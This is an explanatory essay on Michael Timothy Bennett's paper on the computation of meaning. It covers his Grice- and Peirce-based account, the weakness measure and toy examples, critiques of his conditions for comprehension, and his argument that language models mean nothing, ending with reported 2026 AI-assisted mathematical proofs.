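# Michael Timothy Bennett's "On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors"

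## What does the paper claim, and what ideas does it start from?

Michael Timothy Bennett's *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (2023) is a ten-page paper about what it takes for one creature to communicate meaning to another, and whether a machine could do it. Bennett, a computer scientist who was then a doctoral student at the Australian National University, presented it at AGI 2023, an artificial general intelligence conference in Stockholm. He posted the preprint in April 2023 and revised it in April 2024.

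Bennett's central idea is that meaning something comes down to having a goal, and that goals ultimately come from feelings. He uses "feelings" broadly, to include reward signals, qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and whatever else gives an organism its impetus. On this view, two creatures can understand each other only if they can affect each other, have similar feelings and experiences, and are reasonably good at getting what they want. Bennett concludes that language models of the ChatGPT generation, which learn from large amounts of text to continue it, mean nothing by what they write, even when it is useful, because they have no feelings. He also concludes that a machine with feelings in a different balance from ours might mean what it said and still be partly or wholly incomprehensible to us, which is the closest the paper comes to the horrors in its title. As a remedy, he proposes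 simulating human feelings and training models to form "weak" representations, a technical term for rules that are no more specific than they have to be.

Bennett's argument combines two philosophical theories of meaning, Paul Grice's and Charles Sanders Peirce's, with a small amount of set theory.

### Grice and Peirce

Grice, a British philosopher, published his theory in a 1957 article called "Meaning". It is a foundational theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) separates semantic theories, which assign contents to the expressions of a language, from foundational ones, which give the facts in virtue of which expressions have those contents. For Grice, the facts that matter are what speakers intend. In the version that Bennett uses, a speaker means something by an utterance if and only if the speaker intends

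1. that the audience come to believe it,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that the audience come to believe it because they recognise the intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives an example of meaning without words. You are waiting at a junction at night when an oncoming driver flashes her headlights. You work out that she wants you to believe that your own lights are off. She would hardly want that unless they were off, so you believe it. Her flash meant "your lights are off". Herod, by contrast, presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But Grice denied that Herod means that John is dead, because the head is enough to convince her, whether or not she recognizes his intention.

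Philosophers soon objected to the requirement that the audience believe *because* they recognise the speaker's intention. Suppose Rachel asks Roger the name of an acquaintance walking towards them, and Roger answers "Rose". He knows that hearing the name will jog her memory, so he does not intend her to rely on his intention, yet he plainly means that the woman is called Rose. In 1968 Grice changed the intended effect, so that the audience need only come to think that the speaker believes what he is saying. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer dropped the "because" requirement and asked instead that the speaker's intentions be common knowledge between the two parties. Bennett mentions Grice's later revisions in a footnote but, citing lack of space, works with the 1957 conditions. His own definition of meaning keeps the "because", so the same objection applies to it.

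The American philosopher Peirce held that signifying requires a sign, its object, and an interpretant, which is roughly the understanding that connects them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Peirce's Theory of Signs*). When smoke is a sign of fire, the fire is the object and the interpretant is what an onlooker makes of the connection, so signifying requires an interpreter. Bennett calls the object the "referent". In his example, the word "pain" is the sign, the experience of pain is the referent, and the interpretant links the two and determines the effect on the organism. Simply pairing words with things would be enough for a programming language, where the circuits fix what each instruction does, but not for English, where the same word affects different hearers differently.

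Bennett uses two of Peirce's terms differently. Peirce reserved "symbol" for signs that work by convention, as words do, so he would not have called smoke a symbol. Bennett uses the term for any combination of sign, referent and interpretant. More importantly, Peirce defined the interpretant as the effect a sign has on a person, whereas Bennett defines it as whatever determines that effect. This lets him treat a goal as the interpretant. For example, the same dinner bell affects a hungry dog and a well-fed dog differently because they have different goals.

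### From communicative intention to goals

Grice traced meaning to the intention to get something across. Bennett says this intention comes from intent in the ordinary sense, the goal that a decision serves. The driver wants to get something across to you because, say, she wants to avoid hitting an unlit car. Bennett calls Grice's theory better established, and he offers his own account as a way to connect it to computation rather than as a rival. There is no obvious way to compute a communicative intention, but inferring a goal from examples of behaviour that served it is a problem of induction, which computer scientists know how to state. A goal such as avoiding a crash doesn't include a listener, however, so Bennett has to add one when he defines communication.

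Most of this was in place by April 2021, when Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama, a colleague at the same university, released the preprint *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021). They argued that meaning exists only given intent, and used chess to illustrate what intent might be. People describe the aim of winning with a short rule that any particular game either satisfies or fails, though in principle they could list every won game. A player who has the rule can judge positions that nobody has shown them, and so needs fewer examples to learn from than a mimic who has only the list and is lost in any position not on it. Bennett and Maruyama proposed that intent is the rule.

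Bennett and Maruyama (2021) took the idea further in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a design for a machine that would learn what people consider ethical, including unspoken rules. There they fully set out what they call the mirror symbol hypothesis, which the April preprint had introduced. The name comes from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an individual grasps an object and when it watches another do so. Under the hypothesis, symbols work similarly, in that an agent uses the same rule to guide its own act and to recognise that act in someone else. Watching others therefore calls up its own goals and memories. When it sees somebody suffer, it recalls having suffered and infers that the sufferer wants the suffering to stop. Bennett and Maruyama accept that, because the agent infers others' intent by assuming they are like itself,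 the method gives correct answers only where both parties have similar compulsions and comparable pasts.

The reasoning about similarity would hold without mirror neurons, and the April preprint makes the comparison conditional on popular speculation about them being right. More importantly, Bennett and Maruyama concede in the later of the two papers that an agent without anything like human feelings could still watch how people react and infer something of what they are going through, provided those reactions were relevant to its own objectives. The 2023 paper includes no such alternative in its list of what it takes to comprehend meaning, and requires similar feelings without exception.

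Bennett combined these ideas in *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (September 2021). He defined intent and an arbitrary task, and argued that a system of symbols and the solution to a task are the same thing, so an agent that has the solution can also model the intent of others under similar compulsions. For example, if you see a man take away his brother's drugs, you can make sense of the act by assuming a goal: he is attached to his brother and doesn't want him to overdose. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), lists the 2021 and 2023 papers as the published basis of its arguments about meaning, and credits the mirror symbol hypothesis with informing many of the results.

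Bennett wrote in 2023 that the earlier theory was too vague for engineers to use. It relied on a measure called weakness that he had not properly defined. The 2023 paper restates the theory in a formalism that defines weakness exactly.

### States, statements and extensions

Defining a goal in English would be circular, because the English words would need meanings of their own. This is a form of the symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Bennett avoids it by building goals from facts about the world.

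Bennett starts with a set of states, each a way that reality might be, and singles out one as the present state. He then introduces basic facts, which are formally functions (he calls them declarative programs) that return "true" or "false" for each state. No creature can register all of these facts. Each creature has a vocabulary, a finite set of basic facts that its brain, body and immediate surroundings let it register or bring about. A statement is any set of facts from the vocabulary that are all true together in at least one state. It stands for a pattern of bodily and environmental activity and is not a sentence of English.

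For example, a toy creature might have a vocabulary of four facts: *p* (hearing a dinner bell), *q* (walking to the bowl), *r* (smelling food) and *s* (sleeping). There are only two states. In one, *p*, *q* and *r* are true and *s* is false. In the other, only *s* is true. Any combination of *p*, *q* and *r* is therefore a statement, which gives eight statements including the empty one, and {*s*} makes nine. There is no statement {*p*, *s*}, because the creature never hears the bell and sleeps in the same state.

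A statement leaves open whatever it does not contain. For example, {*p*, *q*} is true when the creature hears the bell and walks to the bowl, whether or not there is a smell of food. The completions of a statement are all the statements that contain it, including itself. Its extension is the set of these completions, and its weakness is the size of that set.

| Statement | Length | Extension | Weakness |
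|---|---|---|---|
| { } (empty) | 0 | all nine statements | 9 |
| {*p*} | 1 | {*p*}, {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 4 |
| {*q*} | 1 | {*q*}, {*p*, *q*}, {*q*, *r*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 4 |
| {*r*} | 1 | {*r*}, {*p*, *r*}, {*q*, *r*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 4 |
| {*p*, *q*} | 2 | {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 2 |
| {*p*, *r*} | 2 | {*p*, *r*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 2 |
| {*q*, *r*} | 2 | {*q*, *r*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 2 |
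| {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 3 | {*p*, *q*, *r*} | 1 |
| {*s*} | 1 | {*s*} | 1 |

Weakness differs from brevity, as the table shows, though the two are easy to confuse. {*p*, *q*} is longer than {*s*}, with two members against one, but it is also weaker, with an extension of 2 against 1. {*s*} has the smaller extension because nothing else can vary once the creature is asleep. The measure comes from a companion paper, Bennett's *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), which gives an example in English. The statement "all things are blue crabs" is short and simple but rules out nearly everything, while a long and complicated utterance may assert nothing.

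The two measures can rank two statements in opposite orders only when neither statement contains the other. Adding a fact to a statement always makes it longer and never makes it weaker, since anything that contains the longer statement also contains the shorter one.

### Tasks and the rules that solve them

A task consists of a set of situations, the correct decisions and the models. Situations are statements that the creature may face. A decision is any completion of a situation, and the models are the rules that pick out exactly the correct decisions. Bennett suggests that in chess, a situation is a board position, a decision is a sequence of moves from that position, and a correct decision is a sequence that ends in a win for a given player.

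Suppose the toy creature faces one situation, {*p*}, in which the bell rings. The table lists four completions. Suppose the correct ones are {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}, so the creature ought to walk to the bowl when it hears the bell. A statement is a model if the members of its extension that complete the situation are exactly the correct decisions.

- For {*q*}, the extension is {*q*}, {*p*, *q*}, {*q*, *r*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}. Only {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*} contain *p*. Those are the two correct decisions, so {*q*} is a model.
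- For {*p*, *q*}, the extension is {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}. Both contain *p* and both are correct, so {*p*, *q*} is a model too.
- For {*r*}, the members that contain *p* are {*p*, *r*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}. The set includes a wrong decision and omits a right one, so {*r*} is not a model.

No other statement passes, so the creature has two rules that fit its experience perfectly. The rule {*q*} amounts to "go to the bowl" and has weakness 4. The rule {*p*, *q*} amounts to "hear the bell and go to the bowl" and has weakness 2. Nothing in the task so far favours either rule.

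If we add a second situation, {*r*}, in which the creature smells food and walking to the bowl is again the right thing to do, then {*p*} and {*r*} together have six completions: {*p*}, {*r*}, {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*}, {*q*, *r*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}. The correct decisions are the three that contain *q*, namely {*p*, *q*}, {*q*, *r*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}. The rule {*q*} picks out exactly those three, so it is still a model. The rule {*p*, *q*} picks out only {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *q*, *r*}. It is no longer a model because it misses {*q*, *r*}, the decision to go to the bowl at the smell of food whether or not a bell rings.

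The rule {*p*, *q*} is too narrow, but it causes no error here. A creature that followed it when it smelled food would choose {*p*, *q*, *r*}, which is correct. In a richer world, where some situation could not occur together with the bell, the same rule would leave the creature with no possible decision in that situation.

Bennett calls the one-situation task a child of the two-situation task, and the two-situation task its parent. In general, one task is a child of another if it has only some of the other's situations and all its correct decisions are also correct in the other. For Bennett, learning means seeing a child task and guessing a rule that will also solve the parent.

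In the companion paper, Bennett advises guessing the weakest model. His proof counts the ways a task could grow, which the toy creature can illustrate. Four of the nine statements complete {*p*}. The other five are { }, {*q*}, {*r*}, {*q*, *r*} and {*s*}, and the child task doesn't determine which of them would be correct decisions in a larger task. These five statements have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, which Bennett treats as equally likely ways for the task to grow. A rule carries over if every statement in the added subset is in the rule's extension. Two of the five statements, {*q*} and {*q*, *r*}, are in the extension of {*q*}, so it carries over in 2² = 4 of the 32 cases. None is in the extension of {*p*, *q*}, so that rule carries over in only 2⁰ = 1 case, which makes the weaker rule four times as likely to carry over.

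All of this assumes that every task is equally likely, and Bennett grants that some other preference could do better on hand-picked tasks. Under that assumption, he proposes replacing Ockham's razor, which says that the simpler explanation is more likely, with "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." In the toy task, both razors lead to {*q*}, which is both the shorter and the weaker model. Bennett's experiments on binary arithmetic, which bear on his diagnosis of language models, compare the two razors in cases where they lead to different models.

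### A task as a symbol

Bennett then treats a task as a symbol in Peirce's sense. The situations are its signs, the correct decisions are its effects on whoever perceives it, and the models are its interpretants. For the toy creature, the bell is a sign, walking to the bowl is part of its effect, and the rule {*q*} connects them. For the word "pain", the situation is hearing the word, and the decision is the bodily activity that completes it. That activity may include activity involved in perceiving pain, which connects the word to its referent. Since one can divide tasks into child tasks and merge them into parent tasks, every symbol is also a system of symbols. For example, "go to the bowl" contains "go to the bowl when the bell rings".

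Bennett defines the weakness of a *symbol* as its number of correct decisions, whereas in the companion paper the weakness of a *statement* is the size of its extension. In the toy creature's case, the child task has weakness 2 and its parent has weakness 3, while the rule {*q*}, which solves both, has weakness 4 for each task. Bennett writes that a parent is weaker than its children, but by his definitions it can also be equally weak. If the parent is formed by adding the situation {*p*, *r*} to the child task instead of {*r*}, it has no new correct decisions.

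The two measures constrain each other. A model's extension must include every correct decision, so no model can be less weak than the symbol it belongs to. {*p*, *q*} therefore cannot be a model of the parent task, which has three correct decisions, because its extension has only two members. But the measures are not interchangeable, and Bennett does not distinguish them carefully. To identify the symbol most likely to represent another creature's intent, he picks the "weakest" and writes this as the size of the symbol's extension, which he has defined for statements and sets of statements but not for symbols.

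## How do two creatures come to mean something to each other?

### Organisms and their feelings

The toy creature has tasks but no reason to pursue one rather than another. Bennett adds the reason when he defines an organism, which has five parts:

- a vocabulary, as before
- experiences, which are child tasks of one large task that contains every situation in which the organism has made a decision and every decision it made (its mistakes count as correct decisions too)
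- symbols, which are all the tasks that share at least one model with an experience
- preferences, a function that gives each symbol a number
- feelings, a function that gives each symbol a statement in the organism's own vocabulary, and so a pattern of bodily activity

An organism's symbols extend beyond its experience. Suppose the toy creature has only walked to the bowl when it heard the bell. The larger task, in which it also walks there when it smells food, is already one of its symbols, because the rule {*q*} solves both tasks. Bennett requires this overlap so that the creature can base its feelings about new cases on old ones.

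When an organism meets a situation, it finds all its symbols that have that situation among their signs. If there are none, the situation means nothing to it, and Bennett leaves open what it does next. If there are any, the situation means something to it, because it has feelings about those symbols. It takes the symbol it most prefers and makes a decision that fits both the situation and one of that symbol's models. For example, a ringing phone might signify both "answer it" and "finish dinner", and someone who scores the first 5 and the second 3 will answer.

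Bennett introduces feelings through David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A goal is a statement of what ought to be, which the organism tries to make true. Bennett argues that natural selection produced feelings, and that they are the original "ought" from which an organism derives all others. He compares evolution to a genetic algorithm that shapes the feelings. The organism then learns its preferences by reinforcement, with feelings as the reward.

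Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" doesn't really establish Bennett's conclusion. Bennett defines a feeling as a pattern of bodily activity that either occurs or doesn't, which makes it another "is". He needs the causal claim that nothing pursues a goal without some impetus. Hume also held something similar, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The causal claim is plausible, but it leaves open what can supply the impetus.

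Feelings also don't affect an organism's decisions in the calculations. An organism interprets a situation using only its preference numbers, which Bennett says he assumes to keep the analysis simple. Bennett's 2025 thesis removes feelings from the definition of an organism. An organism there has a vocabulary, a task that describes fit behaviour, a set of known rules, and preferences. Feelings still appear in the thesis as "valence", the attraction or repulsion that drives learning.

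### Guessing what another creature wants

One organism affects another if it causes the other to make a decision it would not otherwise have made. For example, if you are walking towards a frozen lake and turn back because a stranger steps into your path, the stranger has affected you. If you can tell such occasions from those in which the stranger played no part, they form an experience, which Bennett labels ζ. This experience is a set of examples from which you have to work out the stranger's goal.

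Bennett gives a three-step formula for this. "Argmax" means the members of a set for which some quantity is largest, *n* is your own preference function, and |Z_α| is the weakness of the goal α.

1. Γ = {ω : ω shares a model with ζ}. These are the goals that would explain what the stranger did.
2. K = argmax of *n*(α) over α in Γ. These are the explanations that you would most prefer as goals of your own.
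3. γ ∈ argmax of |Z_α| over α in K. This is the weakest of those, and it is the intent you ascribe to the stranger.

Say that three goals pass the first step:

| Goal | Your preference | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep people from harm | 5 | 8 |
| B: keep people off thin ice | 5 | 3 |
| C: control where other people go | 2 | 12 |

The second step removes C, although C is the weakest of the three. The third step picks A over B, so you conclude that the stranger wants to keep people from harm.

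Weakness matters here only when two goals are equally preferred. If you preferred B at 6, you would infer B, however much weaker A was. Bennett says that the weakest goal is the most likely one without more information, but he puts preference first because the observer assumes that the other organism has feelings and preferences like its own. Unlike a calculation of probabilities, the formula can't weigh preference against weakness.

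Bennett describes the method as imagining that you and the other organism have swapped places, and asking what would make you act as it did. This tells you only what the other organism is trying to achieve by affecting you, and it may have many other aims.

### From manipulation to cooperation

An organism that can infer what another wants can take that into account when it plans. It can also try to change what the other does, which Bennett calls manipulation. If both organisms can do this, each has to consider how the other will see its intent to manipulate.

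Bennett compares the result to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish a betrayal in the next round, so cooperating can be the better choice. Bennett adds that if the other party reads your intent accurately, faking good intentions isn't enough, and you may have to actually change your intentions. The cooperation can be limited to one goal, as when two dogs hunt together while competing for a mate.

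In a population of such organisms, learning favours symbols that work in similar ways for everyone. Repeated interaction then produces signalling conventions, which Bennett says we might call language.

The step to cooperation is the weakest part of this account. Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible, but constant mutual betrayal is also stable, since neither player gains by changing alone. The argument for changing your real intentions also assumes that the other party can already read them, and a theory of communication ought to explain how. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, concede in a footnote that brief relationships and unequal information can make deceit more attractive.

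A later simulation, in Bennett's *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026), suggests a different basis for trust. It modelled a player who could stay silent, make a free promise, or accept a one-off loss of payoff to make itself unable to exploit its partner. Silence and free promises earned no trust. Binding earned a trust rate of 0.44 when the relationship lasted one period and 0.95 when it lasted five. Promises failed because, under the model's payoffs, an unbound player always gains by exploiting a trusting partner. When Bennett added some players who keep their promises, promising earned a trust rate of 0.63. In this model, trust depends on a commitment that the partner can see, or on some prior reason to think the speaker honest.

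### Bennett's definition beside Grice's

Bennett can now rewrite Grice's conditions in terms of symbols. He calls two organisms' symbols "roughly equivalent" if the feelings, experiences and preferences associated with them are similar beyond some threshold.

| | Grice: the speaker intends that | Bennett: the speaker intends that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the audience come to believe something | the listener interpret its situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to the speaker's |
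| 2 | the audience recognise this intention | the listener recognise this intention, for example by using the formula above |
| 3 | the belief come about because of the recognition | the interpretation come about because of the recognition, *since the speaker intends to cooperate* |

Replacing belief with interpretation helps with one family of objections to Grice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example of a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815. The student can't be trying to make the examiner believe it, because the examiner already does. Under Bennett's definition, the student only has to intend that the examiner interpret the answer the same way the student does.

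Other counterexamples apply to both definitions. A station employee announces that the next London train leaves at 4 pm, without caring whether any passenger believes it. She surely communicates that it does, although she lacks the intentions that Grice and Bennett require. Some followers of Grice reply that this is meaning in an extended sense, which depends on what speakers usually intend by such a sentence. The philosopher William Alston doubted that this reply works, but Bennett could also use it, since he has an account of where conventions come from. Bennett also has a problem that Grice doesn't, because his definition of meaning requires an organism to make a decision *and affect* the listener. Taken literally, this implies that a shouted warning that nobody hears means nothing. He could fix this by requiring only that the organism try to affect the listener.

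Words can also mean something that the speaker never intended. A poker player who says "check" when he intended to bet has still checked. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that even what humans say can differ from what they have in mind, and they base the meaning of words on social conventions. Bennett could best answer that he is defining what a speaker means, which Stone and Stojnić treat as a separate question from what the words mean. That answer is fair, but it makes his account narrower than the "comprehensive mechanistic explanation of meaning" he promises in the abstract.

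### Liars and a smile at the card table

The reference to cooperation in Bennett's third condition is a bigger problem, because a speaker can mean something without intending to cooperate. A liar who tells you that the ice is safe has no intention of cooperating with you, but she still means that the ice is safe. She meets all of Grice's conditions because she wants you to believe it, wants you to see that she wants this, and is relying on your seeing it.

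*Issues in Communication Game*, which applies game theory to Grice's idea, offers a good reply. It points out that a hearer who doubts a speaker's honesty still wants to know what the speaker is trying to convey, if only to work out what the speaker is hiding. So liar and victim cooperate in getting the message across, even while their other goals conflict. Bennett's remark about the dogs allows for this, though he doesn't apply it to lying. He may not have meant his definition to cover lies, since he says it "pertains to co-operation".

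The condition may also contain a slip in its wording. As printed, it requires the speaker to intend to cooperate. But the listener's interpretation has to depend on recognising the speaker's intention, so one would expect the listener to be the cooperative one. If we swap them, a liar whom the listener trusts meets the condition. One could also drop cooperation, as Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson do in their Relevance Theory. They assume only that hearers expect an utterance to be worth the effort of interpreting it.

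Requiring cooperation doesn't exclude the cases that troubled Grice's followers either. In one, a man playing bridge against his boss wants the boss to win and to know that he wants this, but an outright signal would annoy the boss. When the man has a good hand, he gives a smile that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous one. He intends the boss to notice that the smile is fake and to conclude that the man has a good hand and hoped to let him know by passing the smile off as real. The man satisfies Grice's three conditions, yet he isn't openly telling the boss anything. He also satisfies Bennett's, since he is trying to help the boss.

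Grice's preferred remedy was to rule out hidden intentions, which would suit Bennett better than cooperation does. It excludes the smile but still lets ordinary lies count as meaning something, because a liar hides her disbelief but not her wish that you believe her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, Schiffer thought it might still fail in some more complicated cases.

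### How alike do they have to be?

Bennett lists five conditions for organisms to comprehend each other's meaning:

1. They can affect one another.
2. They have similar feelings.
3. They have similar experiences, so that each has symbols roughly equivalent to the other's.
4. They have similar preferences, which let each infer the other's intent correctly.
5. They are "reasonably performant", which roughly means as rational as natural selection has required them to be.

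Bennett argues for these conditions informally. The fourth has the clearest link to the formula, in which the observer uses its own preferences in place of the other organism's. But that is only one way to infer intent, and Bennett and Maruyama had already conceded that an agent could also learn something about others by watching how they react. The second condition doesn't follow from the formula. Two creatures that ranked every goal identically but had different feelings about them would still infer each other's intent. Similar feelings are necessary only because Bennett makes them part of what "roughly equivalent" means.

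People seem to understand creatures unlike themselves all the time. In an article for The Conversation, Bennett observes that you would leave a car unattended near a dog, but not a steak. He says a machine could use its own preferences as a baseline for predicting others, much as people do when they ascribe intent to animals. The steak example fits this if you like steak, but a vegetarian can predict just as well that the dog will take it, and dog owners know that their dogs will want to roll in a dead fish.

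Bennett has two decent replies. First, people and dogs have a lot in common, including hunger, fear and pain. He compares symbols one at a time, so a dog could share your hunger without sharing your interest in politics. A vegetarian, too, knows what it is to want food. Second, predicting what a dog will do is different from understanding what the dog means, and his five conditions concern only understanding.

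The first reply depends heavily on the threshold for rough equivalence, which Bennett never sets. He says only that it must be possible to measure how similar two symbols are and to assert a threshold. With a low threshold, almost any two mammals can understand each other, and with a high enough one, perhaps no two people can. It is also unclear how anyone would measure the similarity. Feelings are statements in an organism's vocabulary, and Bennett and colleagues say that no two organisms have the same vocabulary, because if they did they would be the same body. To compare your pain with mine, we would need a translation between our vocabularies, which Bennett doesn't provide.

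The best defence is probably that the threshold depends on the purpose. Two people need very little in common for one to ask the other for the salt, and more for one to console the other after a death. In his thesis, Bennett describes roughly equivalent symbols as ones that result in similar behaviour, which an observer could at least check.

### Predicting what the other predicts

Chapter X of Bennett's thesis restates the account in terms of "selves". A first-order self is a rule that picks out an organism's own actions. A fly on your shoulder needs one to tell whether the room is moving around it because it flew off or because you walked. A second-order self is one organism's prediction of another's prediction of it. To tell Bob something, Alice has to predict how he will interpret her behaviour, and to understand her, Bob has to predict what she predicts about him.

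Bennett says that communicating and misleading require only a second-order self. But his list of what Alice needs includes a further layer, in which she predicts what Bob thinks she thinks of him. Without that prediction, he argues, she can't know that Bob will see what she intends.

The thesis repairs several weaknesses in the 2023 version. Its definition of meaning no longer mentions cooperation, so it can include liars. It reduces the five conditions to three: the organisms must be able to affect one another, have similar experiences and have similar preferences. It no longer requires similar feelings or competence. Alice now uses her own preferences only as a starting point for predicting Bob and adjusts from there, so the vegetarian can learn what the dog likes. Bennett and colleagues had already described belonging to the same species as a shortcut that makes second-order selves easier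 to form but doesn't replace them.

The new definition seems too broad, though. Bob now "recognises" Alice's intention merely because what she does puts him in a different situation. The third condition requires only that he would otherwise have interpreted things differently. In an example of Grice's, Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect Smith. Grice denied that Jones means anything by this, since Jones wants his own role to stay hidden. Under the thesis's definition, Jones apparently does mean that Smith is the murderer. Bennett could exclude the case by writing second-order selves into the definition, because Jones doesn't want the detective to think about him at all.

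Nested predictions also raise an old objection to Grice, that his account requires too much of simple minds. Children communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday but don't pass the usual tests of understanding false beliefs until about three and a half or four. Other experiments suggest that infants are sensitive to what others think before they can talk, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results. Bennett can also reply that a second-order self is a learned rule and needn't be a conscious chain of reasoning. He and his colleagues suggest that cats probably have one.

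In the 2026 paper, Bennett uses a simple game to offer a proof that a second-order self is necessary for communication of Grice's kind. A speaker has to send a listener a single bit, 0 or 1. Half of all listeners take the signal literally and half reverse it, and the speaker doesn't know which kind it has. It can send one test signal first and watch the response. A speaker that ignores the response succeeds at most half the time, while one that uses it can succeed every time. Bennett also simulated a harder version with more symbols and more ways to scramble them. Speakers that assumed the listener decoded signals as before succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time, and those that sent two well-chosen test signals succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time.

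The game shows that a speaker has to find out how its listener interprets signals, but it is less clear that this requires a second-order self. The speaker only has to remember whether the listener reverses signals, and a modem does something similar when it tests a line before sending data. The result also fits poorly with the 2023 paper's emphasis on similarity, because half of the listeners in the game interpret every signal in the opposite way from the speaker, and the speaker needs only one test to get its message across to them.

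## Do language models mean what they say?

Bennett gives two reasons for thinking that language models don't mean what they say. The first is that a language model has no feelings, so nothing drives it. The second is that training leaves it with a poor grasp of what different cases have in common, which would be a problem even for a model with feelings like ours.

### The argument from feelings

Engineers train a language model to mimic human preferences, but Bennett says the model has no feelings of its own to give it impetus, so it can't share any of our symbols. He says any impetus it does have comes from our prompts.

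Bennett compares talking to a chatbot with the mirror test, which researchers use to find out whether an animal is self-aware. A cat may attack its reflection because it doesn't recognise itself. A language model reflects our written language back at us, and we mistake the reflection for somebody else because we evolved to infer the intentions of creatures with feelings. People also attributed feelings and motives to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Bennett grants that the meaning we read into a model's output can be useful, even if the model intended none.

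Bennett draws two conclusions from this, and they need different premises. The first is that a model doesn't mean what we think it means, which follows if it lacks *human-like* feelings. The second is that models "do not mean anything at all". For that, they would have to lack feelings of every kind, because his definition of an organism doesn't require human-like feelings.

### The hall of mirrors

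Bennett says that even if a model like ChatGPT were given human-like feelings, it would still not be "reasonably performant", the last of his five conditions for comprehension, because it needs so much training data. He suggests that training may produce any function that fits the data, with some bias toward simple ones, rather than select the weakest (the one that rules out least).

Bennett illustrates this with a hall of mirrors that shows one object from four angles. A good representation uses a single symbol for the object and treats the four reflections as signs of it. A convoluted one uses a separate symbol for each reflection, so it works for the four familiar angles but not for a fifth.

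Bennett offers two pieces of evidence that language models are like this. One is that they could imitate arithmetic without understanding it, for which he cites a 2020 article about GPT-3. The other is a query he gave Microsoft's Bing Chat on 2 February 2023, with the name and location of a little-known person whose various jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites. Bing's answer was that several people of that name lived in the area, each with a different job or hobby. A single query is weak evidence, and this mistake doesn't clearly support his claim, since a careful human who found different jobs listed on different sites might also suspect that they belonged to different people.

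### Weakest against shortest

An experiment in the companion paper on weakness bears on this diagnosis. Bennett wrote a program to learn binary addition and multiplication from examples. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer. A complete task had sixteen strings, one for each possible input. The program deleted the bit at one position from every string and then had to restore it. In each trial, it was given between 4 and 14 of the complete strings and found the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted them. A rule generalised if it reproduced exactly the right sixteen strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

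| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule generalised | Shortest rule generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better in every row, and much better with 14 examples, though for addition with 6 examples the difference is well within the margin of error. Bennett reports that the weakest rule generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The factor of 5 comes from multiplication with 6 examples, where the rates were 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and the margin of error on the 1 per cent includes zero. In a survey of the field, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) calls the same range a "110-500% improvement". This is a mistake, since 1.1 times the rate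 is a 10 per cent improvement.

Bennett also measured what share of the right strings each rule recovered. The weakest rule did better here too. For addition with 6 examples, it recovered 75 per cent, against 48 per cent. But this measure automatically favours weak rules, because it doesn't penalise wrong strings and a rule that permits more strings tends to catch more of the right ones.

Bennett's proof that the weakest rule is best treats all tasks as equally likely. In effect, each decision outside the known task is as likely to be correct as incorrect, so the examples carry no information about those decisions. But arithmetic and English are full of regularities, so the experiment, which at least used real arithmetic, is more useful to Bennett than the proof.

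Bennett didn't test a language model or any other neural network. He wrote only that language models "may be" prone to fabrication because engineers train them to minimise prediction error rather than to maximise weakness. He left the question of how to maximise weakness in a neural network to future research.

### Mathematics as a test

Poor arithmetic is no longer evidence about current models. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several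 proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another famous open question, in September.

This counts against the hall of mirrors. Bennett inferred from models' failure to generalise that their representations are unconnected, but a model that helps to prove a theorem nobody had proved in 167 years is generalising very well. In his 2025 survey, Bennett wrote that models like GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will", though he limited this to models that rely on scale alone. He classed OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem in steps before answering, as a hybrid. He could say the same of Claude working with a mathematician and a proof checker,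 but then his diagnosis would no longer cover the systems that people use.

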